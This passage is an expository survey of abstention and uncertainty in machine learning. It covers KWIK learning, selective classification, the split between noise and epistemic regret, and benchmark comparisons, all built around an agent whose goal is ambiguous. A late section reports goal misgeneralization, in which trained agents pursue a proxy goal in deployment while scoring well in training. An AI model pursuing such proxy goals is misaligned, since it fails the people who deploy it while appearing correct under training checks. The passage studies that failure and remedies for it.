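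Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar where one patron starts fights and another prevents them. A fight breaks out if the instigator is present and the peacemaker is not. With three patrons, Ann, Ben and Cal, there are six ways to assign the two roles. Suppose Ann and Ben come in together. The hypotheses with Cal as peacemaker predict a fight and the others don't, so the owner says "I don't know". A fight breaks out, so Cal must be the peacemaker and either Ann or Ben the instigator. If Ann and Cal come in next, both remaining hypotheses predict peace, and the owner can predict it too without having seen that pair before. If Ann then comes alone, the two hypotheses disagree, so the owner says "I don't know" again, and the outcome shows who the instigator is. The owner has said "I don't know" twice, below the limit of five. With 10 patrons the limit is 89, compared with 1,024 possible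 groups for an owner who memorizes each one.

The running example has two hypotheses, so a KWIK agent would abstain at most once. It would output "I don't know" at its first displaced coin, receive the correct move from the designer, and use that label to identify the goal. This works only if someone is there to supply the label.

### A coin that a learner can know and still not call

KWIK learning can also deal with random outcomes if the learner's task is to report a probability. Li and colleagues take a coin with an unknown probability of heads. Each time the learner says "I don't know", it sees one toss. It reports the share of heads once it has seen enough tosses, and a standard inequality puts the number needed at

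(1 / (2ε²)) × ln(2/δ).

The learner needs 738 tosses to be within 0.05 of the true probability in at least 95% of runs. If it could observe the probability directly, it would need only one observation. Noise therefore slows the learning but does not prevent it from finishing.

Suppose the coin is fair. After 738 tosses, the learner reports a probability close to 1/2 and never outputs "I don't know" again. When the task is to predict the next toss, however, Chow's rule abstains whenever the penalty for abstaining is less than 1/2, even after a million tosses.

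The two learners don't contradict each other, because they answer different questions. Enough data will reveal the probability of heads, but the next toss will remain uncertain. The fork works the same way. If the agent has to state the probability that the upper branch is correct, the answer is one half under both goals, so the version space is unanimous and the agent can answer. If it has to pick a branch, its expected loss is still one half. Whether a learner should abstain therefore depends on what it has to output as well as on what it knows.

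### Trading mistakes for fewer "don't know" answers

KWIK learning can be very slow because it forbids mistakes. In the earlier class, each hypothesis labels a single input positive. If an input is a string of 20 binary digits, there are about a million possible inputs, and the learner may have to say "I don't know" on all but one. A learner that is allowed one mistake never has to abstain. It answers "negative" until its first mistake, which reveals the positive input.

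Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, work out how much permitting a few mistakes reduces the number of "I don't know" answers. In their version, the learner sees the correct label after every input. With 10,000 hypotheses and one permitted mistake, the learner counts how many hypotheses in the version space give each of the two possible answers on each input. If fewer than 100 are in the minority, it outputs the majority's answer. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know".

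Each "I don't know" eliminates at least 100 hypotheses, so there can be at most 100 such answers before the mistake. The mistake means the majority was wrong, which leaves fewer than 100 hypotheses. Enumeration then needs fewer than 100 further "I don't know" answers, so the total is below 200. Without the permitted mistake, the limit would be 9,999. The general limit for k mistakes is (k + 1) × |H|^(1/(k+1)).

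| Mistakes allowed | Limit on "don't know" answers with 10,000 hypotheses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9,999 |
| 1 | 200 |
| 2 | 64 |
| 3 | 40 |
| 14 | 0 |

If 14 mistakes are allowed, the learner can always follow the majority, since each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining hypotheses. Sayedi and colleagues point out that the problem closely resembles a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, where each permitted mistake corresponds to an extra egg. They use a trick from the puzzle to lower the limit for one mistake from 200 to about 141.

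Counting hypotheses is impractical when the class is huge, but some classes allow shortcuts. For example, a learner might have to predict whether a lamp is lit, knowing that it lights when at least one connected switch is on, but not which of 100 switches are connected. A learner that always answers may make 100 mistakes. Sayedi and colleagues let it say "I don't know" when the answer depends on a single undecided switch, and have it guess "lit" when the answer depends on two or more. After each "I don't know", the true answer settles whether one switch is connected, and each mistake rules out at least two switches. The learner therefore makes at most 50 mistakes, and its mistakes and "I don't know" answers total at most 100.

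These savings are worthwhile only if a mistake is acceptable. Like enumeration, they also require the class to contain the true hypothesis. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK Learning and Efficient Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, require the class only to approximate it, and find that learning can then be substantially slower, even on simple problems.

### When some labels are wrong

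Real data nearly always contain some noise, which a strict version space can't tolerate. *Agnostic Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2011) extended the authors' earlier strategy to noisy data, and *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2015) developed the theory further under the name low-error selective strategy. "Agnostic" here means not assuming that the class contains an error-free hypothesis.

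The learner first finds the hypothesis with the fewest training errors, then collects every hypothesis whose training error is within a certain margin of that minimum. This low-error set replaces the version space. The learner answers where the whole set agrees and abstains elsewhere. The margin is wide enough that, with high probability, the set contains the best hypothesis in the class, the one with the lowest error on the full distribution of inputs. Whenever the learner answers, it therefore gives the same answer as the best hypothesis.

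This guarantee is weaker than zero errors, because the learner also makes the best hypothesis's mistakes. At a fork where the upper branch is correct 60% of the time, every low-error hypothesis may predict the upper branch once there is enough data. The learner then predicts it too and is wrong 40% of the time, although Chow's rule would abstain there for any abstention penalty below 0.4. More data won't change this, since the hypotheses already agree.

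When the odds are exactly even, the two reasons for abstaining become harder to tell apart. A hypothesis that always picks the upper branch and one that always picks the lower branch make equally many errors on average. If the class contains both and they agree elsewhere, both can stay in the low-error set, and the learner abstains because of a disagreement created by noise. This helps explain why the coverage results of Wiener and El-Yaniv need a condition on the noise. The condition holds, for example, if the probability of each label differs from one half by at least a fixed amount at every input.

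Wiener and El-Yaniv show that the learner would lose the guarantee if it accepted a large majority instead of unanimity. The best hypothesis might differ from all the others on one rare input that the training data happen to miss. The learner's prediction would then disagree with the best hypothesis on that input, however large a majority it required.

The guarantee requires a very wide margin. For lines in a plane and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a margin of about 0.9 with 1,000 examples. If the best line misclassifies 5% of the training data, the set includes lines that misclassify 90% of it, and the learner will abstain almost everywhere. With 100,000 examples the margin is still about 0.11. Under favourable conditions, the share of abstentions falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of examples, so making it ten times smaller takes about 100 times as much data. In the noise-free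 case, the limit for a finite class is inversely proportional to the number of examples.

*The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (2017) narrows the margin when the best hypothesis makes few errors. The limit on abstentions then depends on the best hypothesis's error rate plus a term that shrinks in proportion to the number of examples. If the best hypothesis is nearly perfect, the limit falls nearly as fast as it would without noise.

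### Comparing disagreement with distance from the boundary

The low-error set is usually infinite, but the learner can again test one input at a time. It trains the best classifier it can, then the best one that gives the new input the opposite label. El-Yaniv and Wiener call the resulting increase in training error the disbelief index. The larger the index, the worse the opposite label fits the training data. When the index is small, some low-error hypothesis gives the opposite label, so the learner should abstain. Wiener and El-Yaniv prove that abstaining when the index falls within the margin is equivalent to the low-error selective strategy. The separability test for linear classifiers is the noise-free version of this test.

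The linear classifier with the fewest errors on noisy data is very hard to compute, so both papers used an approximation. They trained support vector machines, which fit a boundary with a wide gap on either side, and set a very high penalty for training errors. To force a label on a new input, they added the input to the training data with ten times the weight of all the other examples combined. The index varied a lot between samples, so they computed it on 11 random resamples of the training data and took the median. When two inputs had the same index, they used distance from the boundary to decide which to reject first.

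Wiener and El-Yaniv tested the disbelief index on six public medical data sets, with 100 training examples and usually 200 test examples in each of 500 repetitions. At each level of coverage, they compared its error rate with that of a support vector machine that rejects the inputs closest to its boundary. With straight boundaries, the index did better on five data sets, and they found no significant difference on the sixth, which was about hepatitis. With curved boundaries, the index had a significant advantage on all six.

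The clearest result came from Pima, one of the six data sets. Rejecting inputs by distance never brought the error below 8%, however many were rejected, while rejecting them by the disbelief index brought it steadily down to zero as coverage fell. The 8% floor means that some of the inputs farthest from the boundary were misclassified, as the point (8, 10) would be if it turned out to be negative.

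These results support using disagreement to rank inputs, but they don't test the guarantee. With only 100 training examples, the theoretical margin is far too wide to use, so the researchers rejected the inputs with the lowest index until they reached each level of coverage. The index also used 11 resamples, while the distance came from a single classifier. Averaging several models can improve a ranking by itself, as Rabanser and Papernot found with ensembles, so some of the index's advantage may come from the resampling. Averaging the distances over the resamples too would settle this.

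The method is also slow. It requires 2,200 training runs with a forced label for 200 test inputs, whereas the distances require only one ordinary run. El-Yaniv and Wiener suggest that a large pool of unlabelled inputs could reduce this computation. The learner would compute the index once for the whole pool, then train a second classifier to predict which inputs to reject. That classifier would have learned from a sample, so its decisions on inputs unlike those in the pool would need a separate check.

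## Separating noise from disagreement at a single input

The consistent selective strategy abstains whenever one hypothesis in the version space disagrees with the others, however improbable that hypothesis is. A Bayesian learner instead weights each hypothesis by its probability. It starts with weights chosen before it sees any data (the prior), multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the observed labels, and rescales the results to add up to 1. These are the posterior weights. Averaging the label probabilities of all hypotheses by these weights gives the posterior predictive. The weights also let the learner calculate how much of its expected loss at a single input comes from label noise and how much from not knowing the true hypothesis.

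### Splitting the expected loss

Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, define three quantities for each input.

- T, the total expected loss, is what the learner expects to lose with the answer that looks best under the posterior predictive.
- A, the noise part, is what someone who knew the true hypothesis would still expect to lose. The learner doesn't know which hypothesis is true, so it averages this loss over all of them by weight.
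- E, the regret part, is what the learner could expect to save by finding out the true hypothesis before it answers.

By definition, T = A + E. If every error has a loss of 1, the formulas are short:

T = 1 − (highest probability in the posterior predictive)

A = 1 − (average of each hypothesis's own highest probability)

E = T − A

E is never negative, because someone who knows the true hypothesis can always give the answer that the learner would have given.

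In the running example, suppose "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" are equally probable. Until now the only noise was at the fork. Suppose also that 2% of the recorded moves elsewhere are wrong, so each hypothesis assigns probability 0.98 to the move its goal requires.

| Input | "Get the coin" | "Go to the right-hand end" | Posterior predictive | T | A | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
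| Familiar level | right 0.98 | right 0.98 | right 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Fork | upper 0.50 | upper 0.50 | upper 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Displaced coin | left 0.98 | right 0.98 | left 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

At the displaced coin, one hypothesis gives "left" a probability of 0.98 and the other gives it 0.02. These average to 0.50, so the learner expects to be wrong half the time. Someone who knew the goal would be wrong 2% of the time, so the remaining 48% is regret. T is the same at the fork, and only splitting it into noise and regret shows that the causes are different.

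### Measuring disagreement in bits

Much of the literature makes the same split with entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. An outcome with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on has an entropy of −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ bits. A fair coin has 1 bit and a certain outcome has none. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, take the entropy of the posterior predictive as the total uncertainty and the average entropy of the separate hypotheses as the noise part. The difference is the mutual information between the answer and the hypothesis:

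mutual information = entropy of the average − average of the entropies.

The fork and the displaced coin both have a total entropy of 1 bit. At the fork, each hypothesis also has an entropy of 1 bit, so the mutual information is 0. At the displaced coin, each hypothesis has an entropy of 0.14 bits, so the mutual information is about 0.86 bits.

Franc and Paplham show that mutual information is a form of regret. It equals E when the learner predicts probabilities and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. For numerical predictions with squared loss, E is the variance of the hypotheses' mean predictions, another common measure of disagreement.

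Mutual information is also the amount the learner can expect one label to reveal about the true hypothesis. With two equally probable goals, the learner has 1 bit of uncertainty about the goal. One label at a displaced coin removes about 0.86 bits on average, and one at a fork removes none. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, use this for active learning, where the learner chooses which inputs people should label. Their method selects inputs on which the average prediction is uncertain but each hypothesis is confident. They warn that selecting by total entropy can lead a learner to request labels repeatedly in noisy regions. In the running example, such a learner could keep asking about forks and learn nothing about the goal.

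Depeweg and colleagues tested this on three artificial tasks with Bayesian neural networks, which keep a probability distribution over their parameters. After 150 rounds of labelling, choosing inputs by mutual information gave better predictions than choosing them by total entropy on two tasks. Predictions were similar on the third, where the two measures mostly favoured the same inputs. One task also shows that disagreement differs from a shortage of data. An agent moved around a square and landed back at the bottom whenever it crossed the top edge. The training data were scarcest in the bottom right corner, but mutual information was highest in the top right, where the sudden jumps made the outcome harder to learn.

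### Objections to the entropy split

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the mathematics but doubt that these quantities measure uncertainty well. If a learner represents complete ignorance of a coin's bias by spreading its weight evenly over every probability of heads, the mutual information is only about 0.28 bits. It rises to a full bit if the learner has ruled out everything except "always heads" and "always tails" and splits its weight evenly between them. Wimmer and colleagues argue that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should be highest under complete ignorance.

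Franc and Paplham reply that mutual information is the optimal measure for a particular decision, so general axioms about uncertainty may not suit it. This seems right for abstention. If each learner has to predict the next toss, knowing the bias would lower the better-informed learner's error probability by 0.5, because it would then always predict correctly. It would lower the uninformed learner's error probability by only 0.25, because the coin may well turn out to be close to fair.

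The objection to A is harder to answer. A is an average over the learner's own beliefs, so it can be wrong whenever they are. Suppose two equally weighted hypotheses give "right" probabilities of 0.98 and 0.50. The learner calculates A as 0.26, but the true noise is either 0.02 or 0.50. This problem doesn't arise at the displaced coin, where both hypotheses imply the same amount of noise.

The choice of loss matters here too. The mutual information is about 0.26 bits because the hypotheses disagree about the probability. But if only errors count, E is 0, because "right" is a best move under both hypotheses, so learning which one is true wouldn't reduce errors. An agent that only has to choose a move could therefore abstain too often if it used mutual information.

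### Three rules on the same three inputs

Suppose three learners each incur a loss of 0.2 when they abstain. The first has kept a single hypothesis and applies a confidence threshold to it. The second applies Chow's rule to the posterior predictive, so it abstains when T is above 0.2. The third abstains when E is above 0.2.

| Rule | Familiar level | Fork | Displaced coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold on one hypothesis | answer | abstain | answer |
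| Chow's rule on the posterior predictive | answer | abstain | abstain |
| Threshold on regret | answer | answer | abstain |

The single-hypothesis learner is confident at the displaced coin whichever goal it has kept, because each goal assigns probability 0.98 to its own move. The learner still has an even chance of having the wrong goal.

A confidence threshold is Chow's rule applied to a model's own estimates, so the first two rules in the table differ only in the probabilities they use. The blind spot at the displaced coin therefore comes from keeping only one hypothesis, not from Chow's rule. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that a learner with a single set of answer probabilities treats them as exact, so its epistemic uncertainty is zero by construction.

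### When to abstain on regret alone

The regret rule answers at the fork even though it will be wrong half the time. Whether this is sensible depends on what happens when the learner abstains. Suppose the learner can pay a fee d to pass an input to a person who knows the true goal and sees the same picture.

1. If the learner answers, its expected loss is T.
2. If it passes the input on, the person still faces the noise, so the expected loss is A + d.
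3. Passing the input on is better when T is above A + d, which means when E is above d.

At the fork, the person would also have to guess, so the fee would be wasted. At the displaced coin, the person reduces the expected loss from 0.50 to 0.02, which is worth any fee below 0.48. If abstaining means the agent stops and takes a fixed loss, Chow's rule on T is the right one. A person who can see a wider picture is an intermediate case, because they could also remove some of what counts as noise for the learner.

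Franc and Paplham reach the regret rule by changing the learner's loss. When the learner answers, they subtract the loss of a predictor that uses the true hypothesis. When it abstains, it incurs a fixed penalty. The subtracted loss doesn't depend on the learner's answer, so the best answer at each input stays the same. The learner then answers if E is lower than the penalty and abstains if E is higher. Franc and Paplham call this the epistemic reject option.

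Their example is a straight line fitted to ten points. The noise grows from left to right, and the training inputs cluster around 0. The noise variance at 0 is 2.66, so a rule that abstains when T is above 2 makes no prediction there, in the middle of the training data. The regret there is only about 0.3, because ten points determine the line's height fairly well near their centre. A rule that abstains when E is above 1 therefore predicts at 0 and abstains only far from the data, where small errors in the slope cause larger errors in the prediction.

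In a larger simulation, Franc and Paplham fitted cubic curves to data sets of various sizes, with 3,000 trials for each size. They measured the average regret on the accepted inputs across all levels of coverage. Ranking inputs by E gave the lowest regret at every size. With few examples, ranking by T did almost as well because most of the expected loss was regret. With more examples, T became mostly noise, and ranking by T did no better than ranking by noise alone.

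This confirms the derivation more than it tests the method. The simulated learner had the correct class of curves, the correct prior and the exact noise level, and it was scored on the quantity the rule is designed to minimise. Franc and Paplham acknowledge that real tasks would need heavy approximation, which they leave to later work.

### When one goal is much more probable

The displaced coin is an easy case when the two goals have equal posterior weights. Suppose instead that the weights are 0.95 and 0.05. The move required by the more probable goal then has an average probability of 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.932. T falls to 0.068, and since A is still 0.02, E falls to 0.048. With an abstention penalty of 0.2, both averaged rules now act. A rule that requires unanimity still abstains, because the two goals still require opposite moves.

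| Weight of the less probable goal | T | E | Chow's rule on the posterior predictive | Threshold on regret | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.480 | abstain | abstain | abstain |
| 0.20 | 0.212 | 0.192 | abstain | answer | abstain |
| 0.05 | 0.068 | 0.048 | answer | answer | abstain |

The weights of 0.95 and 0.05 come entirely from the prior. Both goals fit every training label equally well, so each label multiplies both weights by the same factor and their ratio stays at 19 to 1. The learner is confident at the displaced coin only because of an assumption made before training, and if that assumption is poor, the training data can't correct it.

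The average also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. An E of 0.048 combines a 95% chance of no regret with a 5% chance of a regret of 0.96. If the learner meets 1,000 displaced coins and never gets feedback, it will make an average of 48 errors beyond those caused by noise. But the same unknown goal determines the correct move at every coin, so the learner will make either no extra errors or about 960. A designer might accept 48 extra errors but not a 5% chance of 960.

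One remedy is to assign errors a higher loss. If each error at a displaced coin had a loss of 10, E would be 0.48 and both averaged rules would abstain again. The designer would need to know in advance which errors should have the higher loss. A unanimity rule avoids this requirement, but it lets a hypothesis with a weight of one in a million force abstention just as easily as one with a weight of one half.

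Approximation makes small weights even harder to handle. Averaging over every possible setting of a neural network is infeasible, so designers usually average over an ensemble instead. Wimmer and colleagues say ensembles usually have five to ten networks, and warn that so few will miss improbable regions. Even if each network were an independent draw from the posterior, no network would have the 5% goal in 77% of five-network ensembles and 60% of ten-network ensembles. In those cases, all the networks would agree at the displaced coin, and the calculated mutual information would be 0.

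### Limits on risk and regret together

A designer may want to limit both the average loss on the answered inputs and the average regret. For example, a clinic might accept at most 10% wrong answers overall and at most 2% that a perfectly informed model would have avoided. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, prove that the rule with the highest coverage under both limits accepts an input when

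(1 − λ)A + λE

is at or below a threshold, for some λ between 1/2 and 1. A and E here are the true values at each input, which a learner can only estimate.

To handle the two limits, the proof penalises each unit of total loss by r and each unit of regret by an additional g. The penalty for accepting an input is then r(A + E) + gE = rA + (r + g)E, and the best rule accepts every input whose penalty is below the value of one more answer. Regret counts towards both limits, so it is weighted at least as heavily as noise. The rule ranks inputs by T when λ is 1/2, as Chow's rule does, and by regret alone when λ is 1. The same family of rules is optimal if the designer fixes the coverage and minimises either the loss or the regret.

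The theorem assumes that ties have zero probability. When only errors count, ties are common, because every input where the learner gives the best answer has a true regret of zero. The optimal rule may then have to accept a random share of the tied inputs.

With equal weights and the learner's own averages from the running example, a λ of 0.75 gives the fork a score of 0.125 and the displaced coin a score of 0.365. The two scores are equal at a λ of 1/2, and the displaced coin scores higher at any larger value. No permitted λ refuses the fork before the displaced coin, and neither does a confidence threshold on a single hypothesis.

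### Other tests of epistemic uncertainty

The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes the entropy split as standard for selective prediction, active learning and out-of-distribution detection, which means telling inputs like those in training from inputs that come from a different source. Researchers often use these tasks to judge estimates of epistemic uncertainty, because true regret depends on the true answer probabilities, which ordinary data sets don't contain. Paplhám and colleagues show that the tasks call for different scores.

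The optimal score for out-of-distribution detection is the ratio of two input densities, which is how common an input is in the other source divided by how common it is in training. If a kind of level makes up 10% of the other source and 1% of training, its ratio is 10. A detector that flags inputs in descending order of this ratio catches the most foreign inputs for any given number of false alarms. The ratio doesn't depend on labels, losses or hypotheses, so it can be high for a familiar level with a new background colour, even though the goals agree there.

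Active learning commonly has one of two aims, which can favor very different inputs. One is to learn as much as possible about the true hypothesis, in which case the best single input to label is the one with the highest mutual information. The other is to make the retrained model as accurate as possible, which favors the input whose label most reduces the average error across all inputs. For example, labeling a level where the coin has been moved reveals the goal, but it hardly changes the average error if such levels almost never occur in use.

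Paplhám and colleagues illustrate these differences with a one-dimensional problem in which they know every quantity exactly. The curve changes rapidly in one region, training data is scarce in another, and noise is high in a third. For each optimal score, they select the 20% of inputs it ranks highest. Of the inputs selected using total loss or regret, only 26% are selected using both. The inputs selected using total loss have almost no overlap with those selected using the scores for out-of-distribution detection and active learning.

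### Fourteen methods on data with repeated labels

Paplhám and colleagues measured regret on real data using collections in which many people had labelled each image. CIFAR-10H has about fifty labels for each of 10,000 small photographs in ten classes. They also used eight DCIC image collections, on subjects such as plankton and tree species, and APPA-REAL, in which people guess ages from photographs of faces. They estimated each label's true probability from the share of people who chose it. If people split evenly between "cat" and "dog" and the model also gives each a probability of 0.5, the whole loss is noise, whereas it is all regret if everyone chooses "cat" and the model gives that label only 0.55.

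They compared fourteen methods of estimating uncertainty. The table gives the ranks of five of them on CIFAR-10H, where 1 is best. The methods output probabilities, and the loss is logarithmic. An evidential network predicts a distribution over possible answer probabilities. SWAG samples networks from snapshots taken late in training. A mean-field Bayesian network keeps a separate probability distribution for each parameter. DDU measures how common an input's internal features were in training. The deep ensemble has five networks.

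| Method | Regret | Selective prediction | Detecting photographs from other classes | Active learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| SWAG | 2 | 2 | 11 | 4 |
| Mean-field Bayesian network | 4 | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| DDU | 5 | 5 | 2 | 13 |
| Deep ensemble | 8 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. On CIFAR-10H, the correlation between the rankings by regret and by out-of-distribution detection was 0.18 for similar photographs and 0.04 for very different ones. The correlation between the rankings by regret and by active learning was also 0.18. Random variation in training can't explain these low values, because regret rankings from repeated training runs correlated at 0.93. On the DCIC collections, the median correlation with regret was 0.21 for out-of-distribution detection and −0.06 for active learning.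 APPA-REAL was a partial exception, with correlations of 0.64 and 0.47 for out-of-distribution detection but −0.08 for active learning. With only fourteen methods, chance can easily produce a correlation of 0.3 or 0.4, so the small values are best read as showing no clear relationship.

Paplhám and colleagues also had a learner choose inputs for labelling by their true regret, which would be unavailable to any real method. This worked about as well as random selection, or worse, on the DCIC collections, and somewhat better than random on APPA-REAL. Selecting by ordinary scores, such as the entropy of the model's prediction, generally yielded more useful labels on both. Poor performance in active learning is therefore weak evidence that a method estimates regret badly.

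The regret ranking scores how well a method orders inputs by regret, after adjusting for how much regret its predictions have. The evidential network ranked first, but it had the largest regret of all fourteen methods before that adjustment. It fell to thirteenth when Paplhám and colleagues measured regret using squared differences between probabilities instead of logarithms. Across the loss functions they tried, regret rankings correlated at only 0.25 to 0.44, so a designer has to choose the loss function before comparing how well methods estimate regret.

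The rankings of scores by selective prediction and by regret mostly agreed, with rank correlations of 0.96 on CIFAR-10H and 0.92 on APPA-REAL. Paplhám and colleagues attribute this to the data, because inputs with a high total loss also had a high regret in most of the datasets, so a score that worked for one worked for the other. When they trained networks on the full spread of human labels instead of one label per image, regret made up less of the loss, and total loss and regret were less closely related. On one dataset of tree photographs, the correlation between the two rankings fell to 0.25.

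Separate estimates of A and E should help most on that collection and on one of pig photographs. For the typical method, though, the best weighted sum of its two estimates came only 4% closer to the optimum on the pigs and 9% closer on the trees than its best single estimate did. The typical gap was still 0.40 on the pigs and 0.28 on the trees, on a scale where 0 is optimal and 1 is random. The optimal rule for joint limits is known, but current estimates are too poor for it to help much.

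All the regret figures come from test images of the same kind as the training images. None of the model's ten possible answers is correct for the photographs from other classes, so nobody could measure regret on them. The benchmark therefore does not test how well any of the fourteen methods would estimate regret at an input like the displaced coin, which has a correct answer but looks unlike anything in training.

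## Which kind of uncertainty an ambiguous goal is

The displaced coin is a case of epistemic uncertainty because the designer had the same goal in mind for every level. Many ambiguous goals don't meet that condition, and most recent research on language models classifies ambiguous requests as noise instead.

### The argument for calling it epistemic

The designer already had a particular goal when training began, and the agent is uncertain only because it doesn't know what that goal was. Fox and Ulkumen (2011) describe epistemic uncertainty similarly, as missing knowledge of a fact that either is or isn't true. Their example is the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, where uncertainty about whether he was there was mainly epistemic and uncertainty about whether the raid would succeed was mainly aleatory. Uncertainty about which goal the designer intended resembles uncertainty about whether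 bin Laden was there.

One correct label at a displaced coin would settle the goal for every later level. Recording errors weaken this only slightly. If 2% of recorded moves are wrong, one label raises the probability of the goal it supports from 0.50 to 0.98, and the expected loss at the next displaced coin falls from 0.50 to about 0.04. More labels bring the loss towards 0.02, the part caused by recording errors.

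Shah and colleagues attribute a trained agent's goal to inductive bias and to random effects such as the network's starting parameters, so two training runs on the same levels may produce agents with different goals. This randomness affects which hypothesis the learner picks, but the correct move when the coin is displaced is the same after both runs.

### Why it can look irreducible

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty in an engineering model epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory otherwise. The goal's ambiguity is therefore aleatory for a modeller who can only generate more levels with the coin at the right-hand end, although the designer could resolve it in one sentence.

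Abdel Sadek and colleagues formalize the problem. A share α of the training levels is distinguishing, meaning that an agent can pursue the proxy goal there at the expense of the true one. In use, the share is β, which is larger than α. On distinguishing levels, some optimal way of pursuing the proxy falls short of the best possible score by more than C, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Consider an agent that pursues the proxy everywhere, in the way that does worst under the true goal.

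1. On non-distinguishing levels it loses nothing, by definition.
2. On distinguishing levels it can lose at most 1, so its average loss in training is at most α.
3. If training stops once the agent is within ε of the best possible score, and α is no larger than ε, this agent passes.
4. In use, it loses more than C on a share β of levels, for an average loss of more than βC.

With α at 0.1%, ε at 1%, β at 90% and C at 0.5, an agent can be within 0.001 of the best score in training and still lose more than 0.45 in use. If α is 0, this can happen even with perfect training, no matter how many levels the designer generates.

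Abdel Sadek and colleagues also study training an agent on levels chosen by an adversary. The adversary searches for levels where the agent has high regret, meaning its score under the true goal falls far short of the best possible. They prove that an agent within ε of the smallest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of the best possible score in use, whatever mix of levels it meets there. If the agent were pursuing the proxy, the adversary would have found the levels that distinguish the proxy from the true goal.

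The experiments used three maze games in which a mouse looks for cheese or opens chests. In two of the games, a mouse trained on a fixed mix of levels pursued the proxy until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the third, it did so until about 1% were. In the game where the cheese usually lies in the top-left corner, all the adversarial methods already worked at 1%. In the game with chests, however, one of them did worse than ordinary training because it estimated regret badly.

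When α = 0, an adversary that only replays levels from the original generator can't help, because it never encounters a distinguishing level. An adversary that edits levels can still prevent goal misgeneralization if its edits can create distinguishing levels. The method also needs a reward that favours the true goal on the edited levels, so someone must already have specified what the agent should do there.

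As Young showed, whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on where new data come from. Bickford Smith and colleagues define the reducible part as the amount by which the learner's expected loss would fall with unlimited new data gathered under a stated policy. At the displaced coin, that amount is 0 if the policy is to generate ordinary levels and 0.48 if it is to label displaced coins. Bickford Smith and colleagues mention one restricted case where the policy does not matter, which is a Bayesian learner with a correct model and exact updating, whose data cover the whole input space densely. Training levels that always have the coin in one place do not meet the last condition.

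An agent can also learn the wrong goal from data that do identify the right one. Shah and colleagues trained agents to collect apples and avoid monsters, with shields available for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. In longer episodes, the agents kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, even though no shield had earned a reward in training. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps met situations without monsters and behaved as intended. The rewards in the short episodes contained enough information to tell the two goals apart, but an agent that confused them lost very little reward.

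### A coverage guarantee that holds only in training

Coverage is an average over a distribution of inputs, as in the definition Paplhám and colleagues use. To derive their lower limit on coverage, El-Yaniv and Wiener assume that later inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples, but goal misgeneralization arises mainly when later inputs come from a different one.

Suppose displaced coins have probability 0 in training and the learner abstains wherever the two goals disagree. If we count a report of even odds at a fork as an answer, the learner's coverage on training levels is 100%. In use, it abstains at every displaced coin until it learns the goal. Its coverage therefore falls to 50% if half of the inputs are displaced coins, and to 0 if all of them are. The learner is still guaranteed to make no errors, but it is no longer guaranteed to answer most of the time.

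Very rare displaced coins lead to nearly the same result. If 1 training level in 10,000 contains one, the probability that 10,000 levels contain none is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37.

In more than a third of such training sets, both goals remain consistent with the data. The coverage limit still holds. With two hypotheses and δ = 0.05, it guarantees coverage of at least 99.96% on training levels, and the actual coverage is 99.99%. A designer who wants a 95% chance of at least one displaced coin needs about 30,000 levels, and even then the coin may not affect what the system learns.

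The limit on abstentions carries over to a new distribution if no input becomes much more common. If every kind of input is at most k times as common in use as in training, the share of abstentions is at most k times as large. For example, if hypotheses disagree on 0.01% of training levels and k = 100, the learner abstains on at most 1% of inputs in use. No value of k is large enough if inputs that had probability 0 in training can appear in use.

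KWIK learning avoids the problem because its limit on "I don't know" answers holds for any sequence of inputs, as long as someone supplies the correct move after each input.

### Several quantities under two names

Hüllermeier and Waegeman follow Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen in treating the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as relative to a chosen model. They add that measuring an extra feature tends to reduce aleatoric uncertainty but increase epistemic uncertainty, because a more detailed description needs more data to fit.

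Bickford Smith and colleagues go further, arguing that two words can't cover all the concepts researchers need: how uncertain a prediction is, how much new data would change that uncertainty, how well the model performs, and how spread out the real outcomes are. In the displaced coin example, three of the quantities called "aleatoric" differ.

| Quantity that researchers have called "aleatoric" | Value at the displaced coin |
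|---|---|
| Entropy of the prediction after unlimited data (here, ordinary training levels) | 1 bit |
| Entropy of the moves that the designer would record there | 0.14 bits |
| Average entropy of the separate hypotheses | 0.14 bits |

Someone who uses the first quantity will call the ambiguity pure noise, and someone who uses either of the others will call it almost entirely epistemic, even if the two agree on every fact about the game.

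Mutual information has a related weakness. Bickford Smith and colleagues show that it is only an estimate of how much a prediction's entropy will eventually fall, and often a poor one when there is little data. Their result assumes that the data eventually single out one hypothesis. For the displaced coin, mutual information is 0.86 bits, but ordinary training levels will never reduce the entropy.

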